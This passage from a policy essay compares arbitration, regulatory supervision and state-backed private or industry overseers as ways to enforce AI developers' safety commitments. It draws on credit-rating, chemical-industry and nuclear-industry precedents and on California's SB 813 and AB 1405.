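But this is not enough to make safety spread. A developer that thinks a safe and an unsafe rival equally likely compares the sums of the two rows, and prefers safety only when

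d > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent, even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact before the race begins. The pact holds only if both agree. A developer that joins and then acts unsafely loses speed as a penalty. Either the betrayed partner imposes the penalty, which also slows that partner somewhat, or an outside institution does. Developers may also refuse to join without penalty.

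In the lower part of the problem range, the most successful strategy is to join the pact, act safely with a partner that also joins, punish a partner that cheats, and act unsafely against anyone who stays out. Refusing to sign then brings no advantage, since the other side will race too. At higher risks, developers tend to act safely even without joining. The results are similar when the outside institution does the punishing, which is the version closest to arbitration. But if the betrayed partner has to punish and loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers join intending to cheat.

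When the risk is below the first threshold, developers that openly refuse to join come to dominate. Han and colleagues count this as a success, because unsafe racing then gives the developers a higher average payoff, and they warn that punishing all unsafe behaviour would suppress it. However, a disaster in their model destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. Suppose it also costs outsiders h times the prize. Safety is then better for everyone taken together when

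d > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

With s still at 1.5, the threshold falls from 33 percent to 17 percent if outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, and to about 3 percent if they lose nine times as much. Developers who consider only their own payoffs would still stay out of the pact at many of these risk levels. A voluntary pact may therefore work well for dangers that developers bear themselves, but badly for those that fall mostly on other people.

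The model also assumes that cheating is detected during the race and punished soon enough to matter. The arbitrations in Bangladesh took more than a year, while Firm A leads its rival by three weeks.

### Firm A before the arbitrators

Firm A would first have to sign a contract with someone. A rival developer would have a commercial reason to complain about an early launch, and a large customer would have some bargaining power, but neither represents the people most at risk from hacking. An association of hospitals, local authorities and other likely victims, with enough money to pursue a case, would be closer to the unions in Bangladesh. The contract would have to run for a fixed period and prevent Firm A from escaping it by amending its framework. It should also state that the relationship is commercial, since some countries apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes.

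The arbitrators would only have to decide whether the outside test took place in time, not whether the model was dangerous. This avoids most of the Bond Market Association's objection about judgement.

Detecting breaches would remain the weak point if the association had to wait for a leak. The contract could therefore require Firm A to hand over a certificate from the tester 30 days before each release. If no certificate arrived, the association could file a claim at once. The arbitrators could order Firm A to produce its correspondence with the tester and the internal approval for the launch, and could count a refusal as evidence against it. Arbitrators have less power over people outside the contract, such as former employees, and may need a court's help to get evidence from them.

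An ordinary arbitration would come too late, because appointing the panel alone can take months. Many institutions now offer emergency arbitrators for this reason. The International Chamber of Commerce has done so since 2012, and under its rules the arbitrator should issue an order within 15 days of receiving the file. With 30 days' notice, that leaves time to order Firm A to postpone the release until the test is done. Firm A would be bound by contract to obey, although countries differ in how readily their courts enforce emergency orders. A three-week delay would wipe out the $300 million gain, so nobody would need to calculate a fine.

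Once the model is on sale, money is a harder remedy. Ordinary damages compensate the complainant for its loss, and the association may have lost nothing. The contract could instead set a fixed payment, perhaps to a fund for hospital cybersecurity. If the certificate rule gives the association a 90 percent chance of winning, the payment alone would deter Firm A only if it exceeded $333 million. If the case depends on a leak and the chance is only 10 percent, the payment would have to exceed $3 billion. English and American courts can refuse to enforce contractual payments that are out of proportion to the interest they protect, and they would examine the larger sum much more closely.

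A contract between rival developers, like the one in the game model, may also conflict with competition law. American and European rules restrict agreements between competitors that limit output or delay products, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A shared standard for outside testing would be easier to defend than an agreement on when to launch. Developers could also reduce the legal risk by each signing separately with the victims' association and not sharing their release plans with one another.

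AI developers already use arbitration in disputes with customers. OpenAI's terms of use have required it for most disputes with American users since 2023. But these clauses cover only a user's own dispute with the company. The safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 left decisions to the companies' own executives, committees and boards, and none gave outsiders the right to start arbitration over a breach.

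## The case for supervision by a regulator

A regulator gets its power from legislation and doesn't need a firm's consent, so it can act against a firm that would never sign an arbitration clause. It can also act before anyone has suffered harm. How much it can do about a breach of a voluntary code depends on how the law treats the code.

### Four kinds of public backing

The strongest form of supervision is to write the code into law, as the European Union did for credit rating agencies after the financial crisis. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), IOSCO's code inspired many of the planned rules. This would limit the cost of adapting, since many agencies already followed the code voluntarily. Once a provision is law, a firm can no longer depart from it merely by explaining why.

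A public authority can also check compliance without any power to punish. Before the European law, CESR assessed the agencies against IOSCO's code once a year, but it could not fine them or order them to change. An authority like this may find and publicise a breach, but any sanction still has to come from the market.

Under European product law, a company can meet a legal duty by following a voluntary standard. For example, the law presumes that a toy meets legal safety requirements if its maker followed the official European toy standards. A maker may use another method, but must then have an approved outside body examine the toy, which takes time and money.

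A regulator can treat a false claim to follow a code as deception. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission, partly over its claim to follow an advertising industry code on disclosing data collection. The commission could seek a fine because Google was already bound by an order from an earlier case. Punishing deception requires no special rules for the industry, but it cannot be used against a firm that promises nothing, and it gives firms a reason to make their promises vaguer.

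### CESR's four options

In July 2004, the European Commission asked CESR whether the European Union should register rating agencies, so CESR had to compare arrangements like these. Its final advice, CESR (2005), set out four options.

| Option | Arrangement | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agencies apply IOSCO's code themselves | Regulators can see how the new code works before deciding whether to intervene | Agencies may apply it badly and disclose little |
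| B | An auditor certifies compliance, or a public or semi-public arbitration body enforces the code | Borrowers, and perhaps investors, have somewhere to complain | No obviously independent body existed, and its powers were unclear |
| C | A public authority recognises or authorises agencies | The market can be more confident in agencies' procedures, and agencies have more reason to be diligent | Higher costs, possibly less competition, and an apparent guarantee of quality |
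| D | Banking supervisors check the code when they decide whose ratings banks may use | Agencies avoid two overlapping regimes | Banking supervisors have narrower aims, and some agencies would escape |

Option C covered two regimes. In the lighter one, agencies could choose to apply for recognition, and an agency that stopped meeting the conditions would lose that recognition, which would hurt its reputation. In the stronger one, agencies would need authorisation to operate in the European Union. Either regime could use IOSCO's code, or more detailed rules based on it, as the test.

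Option D built on a planned law about bank capital, the financial cushion a bank must hold against losses. The law would let banks use credit ratings to calculate how much capital they needed, but only ratings from agencies that a supervisor had recognised. The same supervisors could have checked whether agencies complied with IOSCO's code. CESR objected that these supervisors cared only whether ratings were good enough for the capital calculation, whereas securities regulators also cared about how agencies presented and disclosed them. Under this option, an agency that never sought recognition could have ignored the code.

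The argument for Option A was that nobody had yet identified a clear market failure. Concern for their reputations already gave agencies a reason to comply, and the threat of regulation gave them another. Most respondents to the consultation wanted to rely on these two pressures alone.

Many also feared that investors would treat official recognition as a guarantee of good ratings. CESR warned that an easy test for recognition could give poor agencies a European stamp of quality, while a demanding one could make recognition slow. Supporters of supervision can reply that recognition would cover only an agency's procedures, and CESR stressed that IOSCO's code would not necessarily make ratings more accurate. But an investor looking at an official list of agencies may well miss that distinction. A better reply is that governments were already endorsing ratings by letting banks use them to calculate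 their capital requirements, and refusing to supervise agencies' conduct would not have removed that endorsement.

CESR could not decide whether regulation would help or hurt competition. Most respondents expected it to raise the cost of entering the market, but small agencies thought official recognition might give them the credibility they lacked. CESR concluded that competition was not a strong reason for or against a regulatory system.

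A clear majority of CESR's members preferred Option A for the time being. The code was only three months old, and if the agencies adopted it sincerely, a recognition system would add costs and improve little. A minority wanted a voluntary European register with regular reporting, but even they did not want routine inspections. CESR warned in its press release that legislation might become necessary if self-regulation failed.

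CESR also gave a good argument against waiting: "rules without enforcement mechanisms risk becoming weak". An agency might interpret the code differently from the authorities and consider itself compliant, and CESR doubted that the market would put much pressure on it to change. Without formal powers, regulators might not get enough information to judge compliance at all. This undermines the main advantage of Option A, because the point of waiting was to learn how the code worked, and the agencies controlled much of the evidence.

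### The Commission's argument in 2008

By November 2008 the European Commission had decided that voluntary compliance was not enough. Credit rating agencies had given their highest ratings to the great majority of products based on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit), and had then been slow to correct those ratings. Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch had each announced reforms, such as an ombudsman at Standard & Poor's, but the Commission thought separate reforms by a few agencies would not create a common standard.

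The European Commission still considered IOSCO's code the global benchmark for the conduct of credit rating agencies. It found some provisions too abstract to apply, but its main complaint was that the code "provides no enforcement mechanism" and only invited agencies to explain why they hadn't complied.

It compared four policies: keeping the existing system, writing a European code with a monitoring body that had no enforcement powers, issuing a non-binding recommendation, and passing a law that required registration and supervision. It judged them on effectiveness, certainty, flexibility and whether they would create a common framework across Europe. It rated legislation highest, especially on effectiveness and certainty, because only legislation could produce binding rules and a way to enforce them.

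That reason is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that enforcing IOSCO's code would have prevented the inflated ratings. The Commission also blamed poor methods and models, and a market with so few agencies that they had little incentive to compete on quality. An agency could have followed every rule on conflicts of interest and still used a bad model of house prices. The proposal therefore went beyond enforcing the existing code and included requirements on rating methods.

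The proposal also left rating agencies less room to explain themselves. Moody's had been able to justify not disclosing its ratio of consulting fees to rating fees for each client, but the proposal barred rating agencies from offering consulting at all.

The Commission wanted to stop agencies from "forum shopping", or choosing the European country with the most lenient regulator, so it proposed a single set of rules for the whole European Union. The rules would cover agencies whose ratings European financial institutions used for regulatory purposes. An agency that left the EU to escape them would therefore risk losing that business.

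A law on AI could likewise apply to every model that a developer sells in a country, wherever it trains the model. If the market is too valuable to abandon, this is a good reply to the objection that firms will relocate. The reply is weaker for a small country, which a developer might stop serving. The law also would not cover a dangerous model that a developer uses only inside its own offices abroad.

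### Rules before the harm or payment after it

Governments could instead let victims sue for compensation and leave firms to decide how careful to be. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which approach works better: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

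Liability has the advantage when firms understand their own risks better than officials do. It can also be cheaper, because courts need to act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has, and it pays nothing to people who never sue. If a decision adds a risk d of causing harm H, the firm expects to pay

d × s × min(H, W)

where s is the chance that the victims sue successfully, W is the most the firm can pay, and min(H, W) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller.

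Suppose, as before, that Firm A gains $300 million by skipping the outside test and adds a 1 percent risk of a cyberattack that costs outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million. If Firm A is worth $10 billion, it expects to pay at most $100 million in compensation, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it.

A developer that belongs to one of the largest technology companies might be able to pay the full $50 billion. But if the chance of a successful lawsuit is one half, the developer's expected payment is $250 million, still below the gain. The chance could be much lower, because victims of hacking may struggle to prove which AI model the hackers used, or that they used one at all.

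A regulator can punish a firm for a missing test before any attack occurs. This is the strongest argument for supervision when a breach is easy to prove but the harm is rare and enormous. In an earlier draft, Shavell (1983) concluded that governments should directly constrain many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment.

Regulators can also make mistakes, setting rules that are too strict or too lenient. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, accounted for such mistakes and found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better. Using both is generally best, because each can make up for some of the other's failures. His argument therefore supports adding supervision while still letting victims sue.

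### Why a regulator can afford to be polite

A regulator with strong powers does not have to use them often. Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) for combining persuasion with sanctions. Their best-known idea is the enforcement pyramid, a set of responses that become harsher towards the top. As *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains, the regulator starts at the wide base by appealing to a firm's sense of responsibility, and uses coercion as a last resort. It might move from a conversation to a formal warning, then a fine, then the loss of a licence. When the firm cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

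Firms have a reason to respond to the conversation because they know sanctions could follow. John Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, wrote that regulators are "more able to speak softly when they carry big sticks". He added that they need a range of lesser sanctions too. A regulator that can only close a firm may do nothing about a moderate breach, and the firm knows it. CESR's Option D had this weakness, since it might have relied heavily on withdrawing recognition.

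Valerie Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) applied the same reasoning to tax. Taxpayers know that the authorities can use force, but most comply after persuasion and education. She also thought that an authority people regard as legitimate would rarely need coercion. The pyramid therefore allows for managers who follow a code because they believe in it, whom the simple comparison of gains and penalties leaves out.

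Starting gently works best when the regulator and the firm will deal with each other many times and an early mistake is tolerable. It makes less sense when a single release could do irreversible damage. The regulator then needs to be able to start with one of its strongest measures, such as ordering the company to postpone the release while the two sides talk.

### Supervising AI developers

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for supervising AI developers because competition pushes them to spend too little on safety, and because outsiders could suffer more harm than a developer can pay for. It also argues that democratic governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society.

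Requirements would begin mostly as principles and become more specific as knowledge grows. A principle sets an aim, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, while a rule prescribes conduct, such as testing a model with a particular procedure. Rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Some requirements, such as a list of what developers must report about their models, could be rules from the start.

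Rules that require specific safeguards against misuse might become outdated. Many developers have trained models to refuse harmful requests with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. By 2024 some research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A law that required the older method could have discouraged developers from trying the newer one, while a general duty to prevent misuse would have allowed both.

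Principles go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but a breach is harder to prove because experts can disagree in good faith about whether a risk is acceptable. A developer's safety framework could supply some of the missing detail. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its legal duty by following a high-quality framework, much as a toy maker can by following a standard. But the developer writes the framework itself, so the regulator has to judge whether it is good enough.

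To supervise developers, regulators would need information from them and powers to investigate them and correct bad practices. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Officials might also work permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would test models and check whether developers had followed their own policies.

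Schuett and colleagues accept that much of the expertise is in private companies, but reply that officials can judge a safety case more easily than they can write detailed rules, and can ask independent experts for help. An official can find out whether a test took place without knowing anything about machine learning, but deciding whether the test was difficult enough takes nearly as much skill as designing one. The developer may also leave unfavourable results out of its safety case, so the regulator has to be able to demand the original results.

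A regulator that relies on companies for knowledge is also more likely to be captured, that is, to come to serve the industry it oversees. Officials who work in a developer's offices will be better informed, but they may come to share its views or hope for a job there. Schuett and colleagues recognise this danger and want regulators to build their own expertise. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups more power in regulation. A hospital association, for example, could then object if a regulator were too lenient about cyber safeguards, provided it had access to the evidence and to experts who could understand it. Governments can also make officials wait before taking industry jobs, but this may deter the specialists they need to recruit. These measures can reduce the risk, but they are a less convincing reply than the one about ageing rules.

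Schuett and colleagues would limit close supervision to the few companies that develop the most advanced models. They think these companies are large enough to cope with uncertain requirements. They acknowledge that starting with detailed rules could be better if regulators already knew which safety measures worked, if people outside the companies could develop new measures just as well, or if legal certainty were especially important. American nuclear regulation began with specific rules written by the regulator's own experts and later made more use of principles.

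### Firm A and its regulator

Under a law that required only that risk be acceptable, Firm A could argue that its internal tests were good enough. The regulator would have to show that the model was too dangerous without the outside test, and experts could dispute that for months. If the law required developers to follow their own frameworks, the regulator would only have to show that the test had not taken place.

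If the regulator had no legal powers, it could ask for the test certificate and publish Firm A's refusal, leaving customers to react. With powers to inspect, it could demand the certificate before every release. If this raised the chance of a penalty from 20 to 80 percent, the fine needed to deter Firm A without any other pressure would fall from $1.5 billion (15 percent of its yearly turnover) to $375 million (just under 4 percent).

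Moving up the pyramid one step at a time would be too slow, because Firm A makes its gain in three weeks. The regulator would do better to block the release until the certificate arrived, and keep warnings and fines for late or incomplete paperwork. It could act without a contract or a complaint from a victim.

Firm A might try to escape its duty to follow the published framework by deleting the promise shortly before the launch. The duty would be of little use if the firm could rewrite the framework at any time, so the regulator would need the power to reject amendments that weaken it, or the law would have to require outside testing regardless of what the framework contained.

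## The case for private and industry overseers backed by the state

A regulator without enough expertise can have a private body check firms while keeping the power to punish them. This private overseer sets or checks safety rules, inspects firms and judges whether they have complied. Firms usually pay for the oversight, and the state backs it with licences, fines or closure orders. The arrangement combines the three routes IOSCO listed in 2004: private rulings, market incentives and public power, which is kept in reserve.

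Such overseers take two main forms. The firms in an industry can set up one body, run it together and oversee each other, or a government can license several independent organisations that compete to oversee firms. An industry body knows the business well but may protect its members. Competing overseers have fewer ties to the industry as a whole, but each needs to win and keep clients.

The American chemical and nuclear industries both set up bodies of the first kind after a disaster, with very different results.

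### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

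The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, responded in October 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could choose how much and how, and a scheme to save office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

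King and Lenox tested whether industry self-regulation works without the threat of penalties. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

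King and Lenox then compared the association's members with chemical firms outside it. Only 130 firms in the sample took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to belong. The comparison provided no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members, and in another, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, membership had no clear effect.

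Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead, because firms chose whether to join. If firms with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, the code would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. When a plant's owner had several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants to predict whether the firm would join. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for instance, may persuade the company to join, but should not by itself change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

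They found that participating firms' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of other firms. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and also did not find the improvement that the code promised. It found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some of its models.

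King and Lenox suggest how a safety code could make pollution worse. Membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike, so a careless firm that joins faces less pressure from campaigners and neighbours and can do less to limit its pollution.

But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that participation in the code reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is unclear, but both methods found a reduction. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and injures its own workers, so the company gains from learning how others prevent one, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, a code without sanctions works best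 on dangers that firms already have reason to avoid.

The industry later tightened the scheme. In 2002 a representative told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). By 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so a chief executive's signature was no longer enough. This fixed the most obvious weakness, but certifiers assess how a company manages its risks, and a company with a well-documented system can still pollute heavily. The pollution studies above cover no years after 2001, so their poor results apply to the code without certification.

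### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. A retired admiral from the navy's nuclear submarine programme ran it at first, and many of its staff had also served there.

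INPO inspects plants itself. A team that includes staff on loan from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching operators work and examining maintenance and training. INPO discusses the findings with the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, partly so that staff will speak frankly to the inspectors.

Chief executives do see each other's results, however. At a closed yearly meeting, INPO's president showed them how every company's plants had scored. An executive with a bad grade had to face the people who best understood what it meant and might suffer for it. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all nuclear plants, so companies had good reason to care about each other's standards. The main study of INPO, published by Joseph Rees in 1994, is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

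Poor grades also cost money. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost power. The insurer required INPO membership for cover and considered the grades when setting premiums.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far this pressure could go. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's reorganisation plan did not deal with the failings of senior management. The company's chairman and president left within months, and the plant began to restart in 1989.

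Pate could not dismiss anyone, but the company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and the board could hardly expect to get it while the industry's own experts condemned the company's managers. Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence for combining a private inspector with a public regulator, but not for relying on private pressure alone, which had already failed there for years. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

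American reactors did become more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had learned from the accident. Since every company joined INPO at about the same time, there is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason such industry schemes are hard to evaluate.

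### Why INPO had more force

After their disasters, the nuclear and chemical industries both had a distrustful public that blamed every firm for what the worst one did. If a nuclear firm neglected its promises, INPO's inspectors were likely to notice, and the firm then faced its peers, its insurer and possibly the NRC. A chemical company that neglected its promises could give itself a good report and, until certification began, expect nobody to check.

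The industries' structure mattered too. INPO had only a few dozen members and covered every nuclear plant in the country, whereas most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care. King and Lenox also point out that competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members.

Nuclear companies had another advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs through electricity prices, so they could share lessons and pay for repairs without losing business. Firm A's rival is three weeks behind and would gain from seeing Firm A's technical secrets or delaying its launch. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who did not report to competitors, or rules that kept commercial information from those competitors.

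### Four designs for AI

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed to achieve the outcomes.

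State-backed private and industry overseers would relieve officials of writing detailed technical rules, though perhaps not of technical work. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that officials would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether the overseers' results were valid, which would duplicate the overseers' work. The problem is worst for rare disasters, because a private regulator can have a perfect record for years through either skill or luck.

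Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes optional oversight by private bodies. Developers that opt in would have to show one of these bodies that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misuse their models. The government would authorise and oversee as many of these bodies as it saw fit. Ball wants them to examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because rules tied to particular models soon become outdated. The bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

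Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation and sponsored a California bill, SB 813, which calls the private bodies independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill let the state's Attorney General designate them for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to rebut this.

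Thomas prefers an industry body with compulsory membership. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine them or ban them from trading. The SEC supervises it and must approve its major rules. Thomas would have Congress give similar powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most leading AI developers have already joined. Every member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, though a new federal agency could later suspend them.

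| Proposal | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval | Legal protection for an approved developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developers, who must buy oversight | The government can revoke a private regulator's licence | No special protection; oversight is compulsory |
| Private governance (Ball) | Developers that opt in | The government can decertify the private body | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse |
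| Verification organisations (first version of SB 813) | Developers that seek certification | The Attorney General controls designation; the private body can decertify a model | A presumption of reasonable care, which a victim can rebut |
| Industry body (Thomas) | All large developers, through fees | The industry body can suspend a model or ban a developer; a federal agency has the final say | Freedom to agree safety rules without breaching competition law, but no shield from victims' claims |

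The optional schemes depend on how much developers value legal protection. Suppose the outside test that Firm A skipped would have cut the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack from 2 percent to 1 percent. If skipping the test costs Firm A its protection, it becomes liable for the whole 2 percent risk. But Firm A is worth only $10 billion, so even if victims always won, it would expect to pay at most

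0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

This is less than the $300 million it gains by launching early. Protection from many smaller claims might make up the difference, but a shield against claims from the worst disasters offers little to a firm that could not pay them anyway. With a shield, victims may also lose compensation even when a certified developer was careless.

Under Thomas's scheme, Firm A would have to join the industry body, which could suspend the model until the test was done. If the body did nothing, the federal agency could sue, provided Congress gave it that power. Firm A's rival would have a board seat and a strong motive to report the breach. This would help detect breaches, but the same motive could lead rivals to invent complaints or write rules that suited their own products. Thomas relies on independent directors and public comment to prevent this. He admits that a body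 with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need a supervisor willing to intervene.

His strongest argument is that a compulsory body would hold competing developers to the same rules, so none would fall behind by spending more time on safety. Optional certification can't do this, because a developer in a hurry can decline it. But FINRA's history suggests that close supervision by a government agency does not make an industry body reliable. FINRA and its predecessor failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which lasted for decades.

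### Choosing one's own referee

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would usually select and pay the organisations that certify them. This is probably the competing overseers' weakest point. An overseer known for failing models might soon run out of clients.

This repeats the issuer-pays model in a much smaller market. Rating agencies could at least argue that no single client mattered much to them, but AI overseers would have too few clients to make that argument. If five overseers shared a dozen developers equally, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost it about 40 percent of its income.

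A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an overseer has n clients that are equally valuable to it, and one of them will leave unless the overseer ignores a breach. If the overseer refuses, it loses that client. If it gives in, it keeps them all, unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses all n. Let k be the chance of that happening. An overseer that weighs only money refuses when

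k > 1/n

A 2 percent chance of losing its licence is enough to deter misconduct by an overseer with 50 clients, but the chance must exceed 33 percent for an overseer with three. A small industry therefore needs much closer government supervision of its overseers, which reduces the savings from using private ones.

Supporters reply that the government can revoke the licence of a lax overseer, which rating agencies did not have to fear in 2004. Under Ball's proposal, as Thomas describes it, all members of a private body would also lose their legal protection if one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify the body. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lenient bodies and to watch each other, somewhat as nuclear companies did.

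But officials may hesitate to strip half the industry of its protection, innocent members included, because of one company's breach. Thomas adds that a body with very few members would create little peer pressure. For lesser failures, a fine on the overseer or a temporary ban on its taking new clients would be more credible.

It would be better to stop developers from choosing their own overseers. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, supports this. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less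 likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of random assignment alone is unclear. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging an AI model's safeguards. Even so, an AI law could copy the method cheaply by having developers pay into a fund from which a public agency hires the overseers.

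This would reduce the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball value, since overseers would no longer have to attract clients, though they could still compete for the agency's approval. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk.

### What California enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but the law differs greatly from Fathom's original plan. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating verification organisations, and procedures for suspending or removing them, by 1 January 2028. The grounds for suspension or removal that the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. Each designated organisation must report yearly to the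 agency and the legislature on its methods and funding.

No developer has to hire one. The original bill's presumption of reasonable care is also gone. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit therefore gives the developer some useful evidence but does not guarantee protection from liability. This is fairer to victims than the original bill, but it gives developers less reason to take part.

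The law only partly addresses the referee problem. A verification organisation may accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, though the developer can still hire a different organisation the next year.

Connecticut had already enacted a pilot in the spring when Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called SB 813 the first such law in the nation. The pilot lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, LawAI reports. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would go further than either law by requiring the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation. Illinois already requires audits.

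A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI company's compliance with Californian law without registering with the same agency. Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence, though reasonable fees are allowed. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can go easy on a company in the hope of a job and apply the day after finishing.

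People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not punish employees who report them. However, neither law adds a penalty for a developer that fails an audit.

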